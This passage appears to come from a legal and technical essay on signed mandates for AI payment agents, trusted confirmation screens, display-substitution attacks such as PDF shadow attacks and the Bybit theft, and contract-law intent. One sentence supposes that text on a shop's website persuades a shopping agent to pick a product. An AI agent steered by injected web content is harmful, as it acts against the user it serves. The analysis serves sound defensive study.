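In the intended design, an EU qualified signature or seal on the mandate would make it harder to deny that the manager or the company granted the authority. The system is still being built, and Racioppi reports a plan for testing it but no results. He modelled the system on the Italian contract of mandate, in which one person acts for another, and accepts that it is not settled doctrine that his signed records are legal acts of delegation.

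In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) put more weight on whether authority still exists when the agent uses it. They are executives of ChainIT, which offers the system they describe. The system keeps a permanent record of what a manager granted, but that record does not count as proof of present authority, so the system checks the agent's current authority before each payment.

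A payment goes ahead only if ten conditions hold. Among other things, the authority must still be valid, the evidence must be recent enough, everyone whose approval is required must have given it, and the transaction must be exactly the one the system evaluated. The system then issues a credential that works once, for that transaction only. The software that submits the payment recomputes the transaction's hash and stops if the hash has changed.

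How recent a status record must be depends on two limits, one for the level of risk and one from the company's policy, and the stricter one applies. If the risk rule accepts records up to ten minutes old but the company accepts only those up to three minutes old, a four-minute-old record is too old, and the system must check the status again. For the riskiest payments, it must always check the live status.

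The system also reserves money before approving a payment. Otherwise, two agents could each see €5,000 left in a budget and each spend €4,000 at the same moment. Each payment would have a valid signature and be within the limit the agent saw, but together they would exceed it.

Routine payments need no human involvement. If the payee is new, the bank details have changed or the sum is larger, a person with independent authority must approve the exact transaction with a biometric check. According to Blackburn and colleagues, that person "approves a digest, not a screen", where a digest is a hash. This is true of the cryptography, but nobody can judge an invoice from its hash, so the approval still depends on the screen showing the invoice accurately.

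Like the ChainIT design, Mandato evaluates every action, and it blocks an agent if its list of cancelled mandates is out of date. Mandato's main legal advantage would be the qualified signature, which *Provable Authority* does not require. The ChainIT design is stronger at connecting current authority to one exact payment and enforcing that connection where the money moves. *Provable Authority* cautions that its records do not by themselves guarantee that a contract is enforceable or that a court will admit the evidence. A company could sensibly combine a qualified signature on the limits with a status check at each use.

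A status check could also change a supplier's legal position. Under agency law, a supplier that has dealt with the manager for years may rely on her apparent authority after she leaves if it has no reason to know she has gone. The supplier would find it harder to call its belief in her authority reasonable if it had agreed to check her current status and could have done so in a second.

### What a court could find from a mandate

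A mandate is most useful as evidence of authority, and it can protect the principal as well as the seller. If the agent bought a listed bicycle for $340 from an allowed shop, the woman will find it hard to deny that it had authority to buy. If it paid $400, her signed limits show that it exceeded its authority, and the record should also help identify which company failed to check.

An unbroken chain of signatures is good evidence that the agent's key signed this checkout and that an earlier approval named that key. It does not establish who held the phone. If several agents share a key, the chain also can't show which of them signed. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite figures showing that 21.9 percent of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 percent run them on shared keys.

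The mandate is weaker evidence of intent to sign. A fingerprint on a screen headed "approve these limits" suggests the woman meant to approve them, provided the screen worked properly. The agent's later signature is not further evidence of her state of mind. IETF's *OASNT* (2026), a working draft that expires in February 2027, notes that the credentials agents carry do not record that any human saw the operation.

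For signatures that depend on the signer's own knowledge, such as a lawyer's on a court filing, a mandate is no help at all.

### Denying the key and denying the intention

Engineers say a signature provides non-repudiation when the evidence is strong enough that the signer cannot credibly deny having signed. AP2 goes further and promises "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent from the user". A signature can make it very hard to deny that a key was used to approve certain limits, but not that the person wanted those limits.

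The user usually does not write the limits in the mandate. Under AP2, the shopping agent works out what the user wants and drafts the mandate, and the specification does not cover how it does this. The agent must repeat back what it thinks it should buy, and the user must confirm it. This step will catch an obvious error, such as the wrong price, but people more easily miss something the agent left out.

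Suppose the woman told her agent, "I need a folding bicycle that fits the luggage rack on my train, and I'll send it back if it doesn't." The agent drafted a mandate for one bicycle from a list of three models, at no more than $350. She glanced at the mandate and approved it. The bicycle was too wide for the rack, and the shop charged her $68 to return it.

Every signature in this purchase is valid. If the system was sound, she can't credibly deny that her key approved the limits, but she can truthfully say that the limits left out the train and the need to return the bicycle cheaply. More signatures would not help her, because they would only confirm the same incomplete limits.

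Under the objective theory of assent, the shop can rely on how her conduct reasonably appeared, even if she wanted something else. The shop had no way of knowing about the train, so her original request may do little to defeat its claim. The request would matter more if she complained to the agent's provider, because it shows that the agent left out something she had told it.

Checking the agent's behaviour can narrow the gap between key and intention but not close it. Otsuka and colleagues point out that current authentication methods establish who is making a request but not what that party will do next. AP2 goes further because its recipients compare the actual purchase with the limits. But the agent can still choose badly within those limits, and the purchase would pass even if it picked the widest of the three models.

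The record may not explain that choice either. Surapani and colleagues distinguish between the path of authority from one party to another and the path of information to the agent. AP2's mandates mainly record the path of authority. If text on the shop's website persuaded the agent to choose the widest bicycle, the mandates would show that the choice was allowed, but not what influenced it.

AP2 states that if the mandates are successfully verified in a dispute, they can be evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". But the listed checks test only signatures, hashes and limits, not what the trusted surface displayed.

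Her conversation with the agent would be better evidence of what she wanted, but neither mandate has a standard field for it, partly because AP2 aims to keep users' conversations with their agents private. The shop does not learn why she wants a bicycle, but if the agent company deletes the conversation, she may have no proof that she mentioned the train.

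## Did the screen show what was signed, and do people read it?

If the woman with the bicycle disputes her limits, her card company can produce a mandate with a ceiling of $350, signed just after she touched her phone. Holding her to that ceiling is fair only if the phone showed it to her. A faulty or malicious program could have displayed $250 and used her approval to sign $350, and the signature would still pass every check. This is display substitution, in which a person sees something other than the data the key signs.

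In 1998 Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen coined the usual name for the safeguard she needs, "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS). Landrock's company, Cryptomathic, explains in *What is WYSIWYS?* that the term means being able to show that the text on the signer's screen is authentic, and that she can sign only if nobody has tampered with the document.

Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues object in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that the phrase "what you see is what you sign" is "intrinsically wrong", because nobody sees what they sign. People sign bits, but they see only one of the many ways those bits can be displayed. For example, the number 35000 in the woman's mandate could appear as $350.00, or as $35,000 if the software treated cents as dollars.

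Lioy and colleagues therefore compare the signer's screen with the screen of whoever later checks the signature. Let doc be the signed bits, F_S the steps that turn them into something readable on the signer's device, and F_V the steps on the checker's device. Their requirement is:

F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

The symbol ≡ means that both presentations have the same meaning, and this must hold for every later check on any computer. The screens need not look alike, just as a faxed order is still good when the copy is worse than the original, as long as it is complete and unambiguous.

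Suppose the woman's phone shows "Pay up to $350" and a judge's computer shows "maximum payment: USD 350.00". The meaning is the same. If the phone had shown "total cost no more than $350", the meaning would differ, because the ceiling in an AP2 mandate limits the payment, not what she might owe under the contract. That mismatch would come from a careless label, not an attack on the phone.

The signer and the checker can also see the same incomplete document. If a contract contains white text on a white background, neither sees that text, but the formula is still satisfied. *What You See Is What You Sign* (Scheibelhofer, 2001) sets a stricter standard. The screen must show the complete content in a form the signer can understand, and a device that can't do this must reject the document or at least warn her.

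### Designs for a trusted display

One way to deal with hidden text is to sign a picture of the page. The computer has a protected display controller, which feeds the monitor and which ordinary software cannot interfere with. The signer inserts a smart card that stores a small personal image. The card checks that the controller is genuine, and the controller then displays the document with her image as a border or background, so she knows the check succeeded. The card signs the picture once the controller authorizes it.

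The signer must trust the controller and the card, but not the operating system or the word processor. She also has to notice if her image is missing. A signed picture would be excellent evidence in court, because it records what was displayed. It works less well for an AI agent's limits, because a shop's software has to compare a price with the limit, and it can do that more reliably if the limit is a number rather than a picture of one.

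Scheibelhofer's design keeps the document readable by software. It uses XML, a format that can hold a document's content without its layout, and puts the layout in a separate file, called a stylesheet, which a trusted authority signs. In his example, a ministry defines the structure of a sales contract and certifies a stylesheet for it, so that nobody, including the contract's author, can influence how it looks on screen. The software first checks that it has a certified stylesheet for this type of document on this device, and that the device has the necessary characters. It could also check that the signer reads the language.

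This design requires trust in the authority, the hardware, the operating system and the display program. Scheibelhofer leaves the security of the hardware and the operating system to their developers, but an infected operating system can change what any screen shows. Every combination of document type and device also needs its own stylesheet. That is manageable for purchase limits, which have only a few fields, but hardly for the terms of every online shop.

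Banks have customers check payment details on a separate device. Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen describe the usual procedure in *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data*. The customer enters a payment on her computer, and the bank sends the main details it received, along with a one-time code, to a small device she has. She types the code into her computer only if the details match what she meant to pay. Malicious software on the computer can change the payment but not what the device shows.

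The customer no longer has to trust her computer, only the device, the bank and the channel between them. But *Designed to Fail* (2012) reports that one bank's reader, which showed transaction details and connected to the computer by USB, failed to meet a core security objective. The procedure also depends on the customer making the comparison.

In *Display Security for Online Transactions*, Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang (2010) propose having the user's phone check the payment for her. The phone photographs the payment on the computer screen, converts the photograph to text, and compares the text with the details in the bank's message. To deceive her, an attacker would have to control the phone and the computer at the same time. Twelve people took 60 photographs in all with an iPhone 3GS, and 49 produced usable text. Modern cameras should do better. But the design needs two devices, so it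 wouldn't work for someone who shops, chats with her agent and approves payments on one phone.

Kiljan and colleagues remove the comparison because they find it neither secure nor user-friendly to make people check information they have already entered. In their scheme, called "what you enter is what you sign", the customer types the critical payment details into the trusted device at the start. The device produces a code containing the details and the data needed to verify them, and she copies the code into her computer. If she mistypes the code or software on the computer alters it, the bank's check fails.

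A user cannot type in the name of a shop that her agent has not yet found, but she could type in her own spending limit. Under AP2, the agent drafts the limits and she has to catch any errors. If she entered "350" herself on a screen that no language model controls, she would have no drafted figure to check.

These displays don't help if other software can use the key without going through them. *What You See is What Gets Signed* describes an architecture that places a person's signature only on a document they can see. It also manages the keys so that their owners cannot give them away by accident or be tricked into it. AP2's rule that an agent must not have access to its provider's signing key serves the same purpose.

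### Confirmation screens in phones and browsers

Since Android 9, Google has offered a trusted display inside the phone. The Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation* describes how an app can pass a message, such as a payment to confirm, to a hardware-protected part of the phone, which shows it and asks the user to approve it. The approval is meant to be reliable even if an attacker has taken over the rest of Android.

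The signed result is also unusually good evidence. According to Android Developers' *Android Protected Confirmation*, it includes the text the user saw and any extra data the app supplied, so a judge could read the words that were on the screen. AP2's mandate fields record the limits as data, but not the words the phone used to present them.

OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, a copy of a change to Android's source code, cites the feature's low adoption among developers and the large amount of work it required of phone makers, each of which had to write and maintain its own display code for the protected area. App developers had turned to other ways to confirm what a user wanted, such as keys that work only after the user unlocks them. The change notice describes these as "less secure than Trusted UI" but "more wide-spread".

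Google did not go through with the deprecation. OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"* records that developers undid the change, calling it an "inadvertent partial deprecation". Android Developers' *ConfirmationPrompt* still documents the feature but warns that it needs dedicated hardware and may not always be available, so a shop cannot count on a customer's phone having it.

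The first version of the World Wide Web Consortium's Web Authentication standard, from 2019, let a website ask a security key or phone to display the text of a transaction and include that text in what the device signed. The consortium dropped the feature from the 2021 version because browsers had not implemented it.

The cryptography was not at fault in either case. Phone makers and browser developers pay for a trusted display, but most of the benefit goes to whoever later has to prove what a customer saw. Most people therefore approve purchases on an ordinary app screen and confirm with a fingerprint. The fingerprint is evidence that the person was there, but not of what the app displayed.

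### What EU law requires of the screen

Annex II of the eIDAS regulation forbids a qualified signing device from altering the data or preventing the signer from seeing it before signing, but it does not require the device to display the data. The regulation's preamble limits certification to the hardware and system software that protect the key, and excludes the application that displays the document.

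If the woman signs her lease through a remote service, the certified hardware is in a data centre, and she sees the lease in an app or browser that nobody has certified under these rules. Cryptomathic, which sells a product for this purpose, acknowledges that ensuring "what you see is what you sign" is a significant challenge for remote qualified signatures. A court can therefore infer a good deal about the key from the fact that a signature is qualified, but very little about what the screen showed. If her app displayed a rent of €900 and the signed lease says €1,900, the signing device may still have complied fully with Annex II.

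EU payment law is stricter. The "dynamic linking" rule in Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389 governs most online payments that a customer starts herself. The payment provider must make her aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. Any change to either invalidates the code. The provider must also protect the information on her screen against alteration.

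Dynamic linking ties a payment's approval code to the amount and payee shown on the buyer's screen. If a buyer in Madrid approves €340 to a bicycle shop and someone then changes the amount to €3,400, the code no longer matches and the bank must refuse the payment. But if the screen already showed the wrong payee when she approved, the code is valid for that payee, so she still has to look at the screen. Dynamic linking also covers only the payment, not other terms such as the shop's charge for returns.

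The rule fits a purchase that the buyer confirms herself. Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* connects the rule to the Cart Mandate in the protocol's first version, whose signature covered the full transaction. The rule is much harder to apply to an open mandate, because when the woman approves "up to $350" in the morning, there is no final amount yet and perhaps no payee.

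The EU rules allow for an uncertain amount in one situation. A hotel can block a maximum sum on a guest's card, and the code is then specific to that maximum. A spending ceiling for an agent is similar, except that the hotel guest knows who will charge her. In Europe, an agent that is free to choose the shop will probably have to ask its user to confirm the payment, unless an exemption applies, such as the one for small sums.

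### AP2's Trusted Surface

AP2 keeps language models out of the Trusted Surface, so the agent can propose any mandate but should not be able to change the wording shown on the screen once the mandate is ready.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* suggests that the Trusted Surface could be a separate wallet, the card issuer's app, a browser, the phone's operating system, or a part of the shopping agent's own app that does not use a language model.

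This last option is convenient because the user never has to leave the conversation. The model doesn't control the screen, but the company providing it does, so a company that earns money from certain shops would also decide how prominently the screen names the shop. An independent wallet issuer has less reason to care which shop gets the sale, and the shop, the card company and any later judge would have better grounds to rely on what its wallet displayed.

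Whether a person understands the screen depends mostly on choices that implementers have to make: the wording, the order, the type size, and whether she must scroll to the end before the fingerprint prompt appears. Scheibelhofer considered forcing signers to view every part of a document, so that they could not later claim to have missed some of it. But he thought it might be enough to give them the chance to read everything, since a boss who signs the same form every day will not want to read it every time.

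They also have to make sure the readable part of a mandate matches the part that software enforces. Each acceptable product in an open mandate has a title and a code. The woman reads "20-inch folding bicycle", but the shop's software checks only the code. If the agent's catalogue data is out of date and the code now belongs to a child's scooter, she thinks she approved a bicycle, but according to the shop's records, and possibly the law, she approved a scooter. A careful trusted surface would look up the code before displaying the title.

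A wallet can receive the display text and the mandates separately. In the documentation's example request, one object contains the text for the confirmation screen, including a rabbit's $150 price, and another contains the mandates to sign. The wallet has to make sure the two match and, where possible, should build the screen from the mandates.

If the woman will be at work when the agent buys, the trusted surface can show her only the limits, because the purchase does not exist yet. Even a perfect trusted display would prove only that she saw "up to $350", not that she saw the shop's terms.

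AP2 treats notifications as important for keeping the user in control, even when an agent acts alone, and recommends that agents let users manage their active mandates. A message at the moment of purchase cannot replace consent she never gave, but it can tell her about the bicycle while she still has time to object. This matters because she may ratify the purchase if she keeps the goods after learning of the terms.

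### Do people notice a wrong amount or payee?

A display that accurately shows what is being signed protects only people who look at it. AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues tested this with a simulated online bank in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (2008). Participants acted as customers and made a series of transfers. For each transfer, they received a text message with the payment details and an authorization code, and they were supposed to check the details before copying the code. In some transfers, the researchers had changed the destination account number.

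These attacks still succeeded 21 percent of the time when half the digits were different, and 61 percent of the time when only one digit in eight was different. The participants had no money of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than real customers. But real customers make the same check for years without finding anything wrong, which does not keep them alert. International account numbers are also much longer than eight digits.

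Banks normally hold customers liable for payments confirmed with the code. Alzomai and colleagues argue from these figures that this is unreasonable if a significant proportion of people cannot use the method correctly, and that banks should reconsider it. Their argument is strongest for long account numbers, which few people can compare reliably. It is weaker for prices, because most adults can tell $350 from $3,500 and a buyer who approves the larger figure on a clear screen has less excuse.

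*Betrugsschutz beim Online-Banking* (Rötting, Schmuntzsch and Paulisch, 2017), a German study of online banking, found that 28 percent of participants used a transaction code without checking the amount or the account number. Most of the same participants distrusted a phishing email, so they were not careless about fraud in general. They seem to have treated the code as a step to complete rather than a prompt to check the payment.

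Cryptocurrency wallets are a harder test because they often ask people to approve data that few can read. Approving data that the device cannot show in readable form is called blind signing. In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) first surveyed 50 wallet users, about three quarters of whom had used wallets for more than a year. Most said they checked the amount (78 percent) and the recipient (71 percent), but they rarely looked at details such as the expiry time. 64 percent said they relied on a familiar wallet or brand, and 32 percent said they relied on the contract data.

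Qin and Duan then showed 30 people eight simulated requests and asked whether they would sign:

| Request | Would sign | Perceived risk (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Vote in an online organisation | 70% | 2.00 |
| Ordinary spending permission | 43% | 2.93 |
| Suspicious contract | 43% | 2.90 |
| Phishing request | 40% | 3.10 |
| Unlimited spending permission | 40% | 4.33 |
| Transfer between blockchains | 23% | 3.38 |

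The other two requests were a login and the creation of a digital collectible. Thirteen of the 30 participants would have signed the suspicious contract, the same number as would have signed the ordinary spending permission, and participants rated the two as almost equally risky. They recognised that an unlimited permission was dangerous, probably because the screen said "unlimited", but 12 would still have signed it. They were most reluctant to approve a legitimate transfer that looked complicated.

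The exact percentages mean little because the study had 30 participants and used no real money. The more informative result is that people reacted to words they understood but could not judge risks that appeared only in the technical details. An AP2 screen with a price and a product is far easier to read than a blockchain contract, so its users should do better at judging the facts it shows.

Better wording also helps. Qin and Duan built software that translates a request into a sentence such as "You are allowing Contract X to spend up to 100 USDC" (USDC is a digital currency tied to the dollar) and adds a green, yellow or red risk label. They had 64 people review six requests each with this software and another 64 review six each on a standard wallet screen. People with the translation identified risky requests more accurately, felt more confident and reported less mental effort.

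Part of that gain may have come from the colours. Participants who rejected whatever was red would have scored well even without understanding the sentence. The colours are still useful, but people who follow them are trusting the software that assigns them instead of their own judgment. If that software labels a bad request green, its users may be worse off than wary people who had no label.

All of these requests contained something a careful person could have found on the screen. The woman's screen did not show the return charge, so she could not have found it by reading more carefully.

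### Do people read the terms?

Showing her the terms would probably not have informed her either. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those who did stayed too briefly to read more than a small part. The shoppers did not know that anyone would study whether they read it.

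Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, showed 543 students the terms of service for a new social network and asked them to join. The network was invented for the experiment. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on terms that would take at least 15 minutes to read. Ninety-eight percent missed a clause requiring users to hand over their first-born child as payment and another allowing the network to share data with employers and the National Security Agency.

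Students joining a free network have less reason to read the terms than someone spending $340, so the second figure may overstate how little buyers read. But the software shoppers were considering real purchases, and almost none of them read the terms. So a buyer whose agent clicks through a shop's terms is about as well informed as one who clicks through them herself.

That weakens any complaint that she had no opportunity to read the terms. The lack of an opportunity counts in her favour under section 211 of the contracts *Restatement*, but she cannot very plausibly say that she would have read them. But most people do check the amount and the payee when a screen shows them clearly, so if an agent's purchase removes that check, the buyer loses a protection that people use.

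An agent could report the return charge, giving her more information than she would have found alone. But the report would come from a language model, and AP2 does not let language models write on the trusted surface. The charge could appear there if shops stated it in a standard data field, which ordinary software can display without interpreting anything. The screen she saw at home would need only one more line, "Returns cost 20%", and a limit on the same field could stop the purchase when she was at work.

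## Known cases in which the screen and the signed data differed

Researchers have created documents that show one text to the signer and another to later readers. Thieves have taken more than a billion dollars from a company whose staff approved one cryptocurrency transaction on screen but unknowingly signed another. The signatures were mathematically valid in all these cases.

### Documents that look different later

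A signed document is a string of codes that a computer displays as characters using a font. Alsaid and Mitchell, in *Dynamic content attacks on digital signatures*, report that Jøsang and colleagues showed in 2002 how a substituted font could give the same document different meanings on different computers. Because the signature covers only the codes, it stays valid even when a reader's computer uses another font and displays a different text from the one the signer saw.

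Signing a picture of the page prevents this, because a picture fixes the shapes of the letters. Alsaid and Mitchell describe a commercial program that signed any document this way, although it gave businesses less flexibility and produced larger files.

A document can also contain small programs, such as the macros in a spreadsheet. *Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents* (Kain, Smith and Asokan, 2002) examined files whose visible content could change without invalidating the signature, including Word, Excel, PDF and web documents. The signer sees only the finished text, but the signature also covers the program. When somebody opens the file later, the program can display something else without changing the file.

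One safeguard is to sign only plain text, which cannot contain programs. Another is to remove any programs before signing, but some spreadsheets are useless without them. Alsaid and Mitchell propose that the software that created the document should also produce a fixed version for the signer to sign. Whoever checks the signature produces the fixed version again and tests the signature against it. Both people need the same software, and both computers must correctly identify the type of file. The method also fails if malicious software changes the document after the signer looks at it but before she signs.

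### Shadow attacks on signed PDFs

*Shadow Attacks* (Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann, 2021) tested whether a person who prepares a PDF could change what it shows after someone else has signed it. The signer saw an ordinary document, but the signature also covered hidden material in the file. Later readers saw the hidden material, and their software still reported a valid signature.

The PDF standard lets people add to a file after the first signature, for example so that a second party can sign a contract or attach a comment. The original part of the file stays the same, so its hash still matches. The program that displays the file must distinguish harmless additions from harmful ones, and the standard gives software developers little guidance on how to do this.

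Of the 29 programs tested, 16 were vulnerable, including Adobe Acrobat and Foxit Reader. Another ten gave the same warning for a forbidden change as for a legitimate second signature, so a user could not tell the two apart. The remaining three, all on Apple computers, reported an invalid signature after any addition, which kept them safe but also made them reject contracts that two people had properly signed in turn.

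The researchers reported the flaws to the software makers through CERT-Bund, the German government's computer emergency team. Seven months later, on 7 December 2020, 15 of the 26 affected programs had fixes. Adobe and PDF Architect said that their software now compares the document with and without the later additions. LibreOffice shows a document as only partly signed if anyone has added to it.

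Adobe at first declined to treat a related finding as a vulnerability because it assumed that people working on the same document trust each other, although parties to a contract often want signatures because they do not. Mainka and colleagues persuaded Adobe to treat the finding as a vulnerability.

The researchers also published a detection tool. Before a document is signed, the tool scans it for hidden content, but it cannot catch every kind because some preparations look like normal editing. After signing, it removes everything added since the first signature and compares the versions with and without those additions. The researchers developed it on 26 files, mostly from their own experiments, so it may not work as well on other documents.

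The second check could matter a great deal in court because the version the signer approved is still inside the altered file, so she can recover it even if she kept no copy. Mainka and colleagues compare the attack to leaving blank spaces on a paper page and filling them in after someone signs. The car buyer in *United Dominions Trust v Western* bore the risk of such spaces, but he knew he was leaving them. Because the signer of a prepared PDF doesn't know about them, her position is closer to that of the clients in *Mercury Tax*, whose signature pages were attached to different documents.

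### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit began a transfer from a "cold" wallet, which is kept offline for safety, to one for daily use. At least three people had to approve it. They reviewed the transfer on a website run by Safe, which supplies wallets that need several approvals, and then each signed with their own key.

According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who was the last to sign, said that all the signers saw the correct address on screen. But the instruction they signed replaced the program controlling the wallet with one written by thieves, who then emptied the wallet.

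The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft of about $1.5 billion to North Korea, using the name "TraderTraitor" for the group that other investigators call Lazarus. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, describe the hack as the largest cryptocurrency theft on record.

A statement by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation traced the theft to a Safe developer's computer that the attackers had compromised. They used it to alter the website, which behaved normally until Bybit's signers used the cold wallet. They did not break the cryptography. Requiring several approvals did not help, because all three signers relied on the same website and saw the same false screen.

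A hardware wallet is a small device that keeps a key away from the computer and has its own screen. The altered website could not change what appeared on that screen, so the devices might have exposed the substitution. Rivas and colleagues reconstruct what the devices could have shown. Some models display the parts of a request separately, including the destination and the type of operation, and on one of these an expert could have noticed that both were unusual. But the instruction would have appeared as a long string of code, without indicating that it handed over the wallet. Other models could not display even the separate parts and would have required blind signing.

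The type of operation might not have alarmed an expert either, because Bybit had deliberately approved a similar one in January.

The analyst Fierman, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, blames the signers for approving the transaction without verifying its full details on the device. Rivas and colleagues agree that the signers did not check carefully, but they think anyone who designs such a system should expect this. Their view is more useful for judging responsibility. It is fair to blame someone for ignoring a clear warning on a second screen, but much less fair if that screen showed mostly code.

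Several safeguards would not have relied on a signer noticing the mismatch. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet program that can only make transfers, and a separate service that checks each transaction against preset rules. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes that independent signing machines work out what the exact data would do before they sign it. A request to replace the wallet's program would have to go through a different approval procedure. Safe has since added a check that each signature matches the transaction submitted with it.

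An earlier theft from Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending service, happened in much the same way. The research firm Four Pillars, which may hold investments in the projects it covers, reports that Radiant's developers saw a normal transaction on Safe's website and in a simulation of the result, but they signed an order giving the attackers control of Radiant's lending pools. Their hardware devices could not interpret the data, so they too signed blind. A device that displayed the change of ownership in plain words would have given them a chance to stop.

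Bybit's signers were deceived through a supplier's computer, which counts in Bybit's favor, whereas Radiant's malicious software was on one of its own developers' machines. Radiant's developers had arguably taken more care, since they ran a simulation as well as reading the screen, but a second check adds little if the same attacker can interfere with both.

### From blind signing to readable prompts

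Qin and Duan attribute blind signing to engineers who designed wallets so that computers could verify signatures, but gave much less thought to whether people could interpret what they were signing. In a simple example from Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730*, a payment of one token can appear in the data as a 1 followed by 18 zeros, and the wallet cannot determine from the basic encoding rules which token it is or where to put the decimal point.

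Individuals lose money this way too. Wallet phishing took about $83.85 million from 106,106 people in 2025, according to figures from the security company Scam Sniffer cited by Four Pillars. In one common type, the victim approves what looks like a request to log in to a website but actually signs a permission to withdraw tokens, which the thief then uses. Nobody has to tamper with the wallet's screen, because most people cannot interpret what it shows.

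On May 12, 2026, wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the Ethereum blockchain, launched a standard intended to end blind signing. Bruikman (2026) writes in *Clear Signing* that a user's approval is the last line of defence, and that it fails if the user cannot understand the request.

Under the standard, the team that made a blockchain program usually writes a description of it, which gives each action a plain name and specifies how the wallet should display each figure. The author submits it to a public registry, where software checks its format and a maintainer reviews it. Outside auditors can then sign statements that it is accurate. Before a user approves a transaction, the wallet finds the matching description and uses it to turn the code into a prompt such as "Send 1 USDT", followed by the recipient's name.

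Ledger, a maker of hardware wallets, started the project and handed it to the Ethereum Foundation so that competitors would be willing to use it. According to Four Pillars, 44 projects had registered 346 descriptions by May 7, 2026. They included some of the most heavily used services, but only a small fraction of the active programs on Ethereum. Sourcify, which helps build the system, later listed working versions from the wallet makers Trezor, Ledger and Ambire. It was still asking others what was keeping them from adopting it.

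Ledger's customers do not always get a readable prompt. According to Ledger's *Clear Signing overview*, a registered transaction always appears in plain language if it reaches the device through one particular connection to Ledger's application. Through other connections, this depends on whether the website has added support or whether another company's wallet has an agreement with Ledger.

In November the hardware maker Foundation released a test version of a signing app that displays a short code computed from the transaction. Users can compare it with the code shown on a second device. A match is good evidence that both devices hold the same data, and the comparison would expose a substitution like the one at Bybit if the second device had not been compromised. But the code does not show what the transaction does. In late 2026, blind signing was still common enough that companies were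 working on several remedies at once.

### Trusting whoever writes the description

A readable prompt moves some of the user's trust from the website to whoever wrote the description. Anyone can submit a description, and a mistaken or dishonest author could label a dangerous permission as harmless. Ledger lists misleading or incomplete labels among the most common reasons for rejecting a submission. Sourcify cautions that being listed in the registry does not mean a description is "safe" or "approved".

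Each wallet decides which auditors to trust and what to display. Clear Signing's *Governance* presents this as a deliberate choice to keep the project from becoming a central authority. But two wallets may therefore show the same transaction differently, or one may show a description that the other refuses to use. Four Pillars adds that nobody specifically pays auditors to check descriptions, so reviews may not keep up as the registry grows.

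*ERC-8283*, a proposal for a registry open to everyone, warns that if wallets start to block blind signing, the existing registry could become a list of permitted programs. The existing registry's maintainers would then decide in practice which services people could use.

Readable prompts would have helped Bybit only if they had appeared on the hardware devices. Four Pillars points out that an attacker who controls a computer's screen can show false data beside a good description. The signers would have had fair warning if a device with its own screen had shown that the transaction would replace the wallet's program.

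Because the descriptions are separate from the transaction, the user's signature does not cover the words she read. In a dispute, she would have to show which description her wallet used that day. Android's Protected Confirmation handles this better because the phone also signs the displayed text. A wallet could reduce the problem by keeping a signed log of each prompt.

If the description was wrong, the customer's legal position depends partly on who wrote it. In *Curtis v Chemical Cleaning*, the cleaners could not rely on a clause that their own assistant had misdescribed. Similarly, a service that labels an unlimited withdrawal as a login should not be able to rely on the signature of a customer who believed the label. If a stranger wrote the description without the service's knowledge, the customer would have a much weaker case against the service, though perhaps a claim against the stranger.

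### Can the signer prove what happened?

The law's tests of intent allow the owner of a key to argue that their screen showed something other than what was signed. This defence sounds much like regret over a bargain, and a valid signature makes the owner look responsible for whatever the key signed.

UETA requires an intent to sign "the record". Bybit's signers meant to approve a record of a transfer, but their keys signed a record that gave away control of the wallet. On a plain reading of UETA, they had no intent to sign the second record. Unlike people who sign without reading, they had read the false information on their screens.

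The objective theory of assent complicates this, since an outsider who sees only valid signatures could reasonably believe that the signers meant them. An honest outsider could make that argument, but the thieves could not, because they knew the signers did not mean them. Suppose a bank lends money relying on a signed PDF guarantee that somebody has altered to display a larger amount. The signer has a strong answer if she can recover the version she signed, because she never signed the larger figure. If instead her own screen showed her the wrong figure when she signed, her defence is harder, because the bank holds the exact record her key signed.

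In American contract law, section 163 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* covers some of these cases. Apparent assent has no effect if a misrepresentation about the deal's character or essential terms induced it, and the signer neither knew the truth nor had a reasonable opportunity to learn it. The English plea of *non est factum* has a similar test. Giving away a wallet is radically different from moving money between one's own wallets, so the dispute would be over whether the signers took enough care.

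The outcome would then depend largely on what the hardware device displayed. If it displayed only code, the signers could say that they had no reasonable opportunity to learn what they were signing. Their opponent would reply that nobody should approve code they cannot read when $1.5 billion is at stake. That reply will grow stronger as devices with readable prompts become more common, because a company that could have bought one will find it harder to call blind signing reasonable.

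Disputing attribution helps the signer less. Crocker, the Australian director, escaped his guarantee because somebody else had applied his signature, but Bybit's signers approved the request themselves. They could argue that they approved a transfer and that substituting another transaction was the thieves' act, but it is simpler to concede that they acted and dispute what they intended. Section 9(b) of UETA supports this approach because it makes the effect of an attributed signature depend on the surrounding circumstances.

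Those circumstances may also be the best evidence of intent. A writer on the blog Financial Cryptography argues that the events around a contract show intent better than its digital signature does. Bybit's signers were following a routine for refilling a wallet and had no reason to give strangers control of it.

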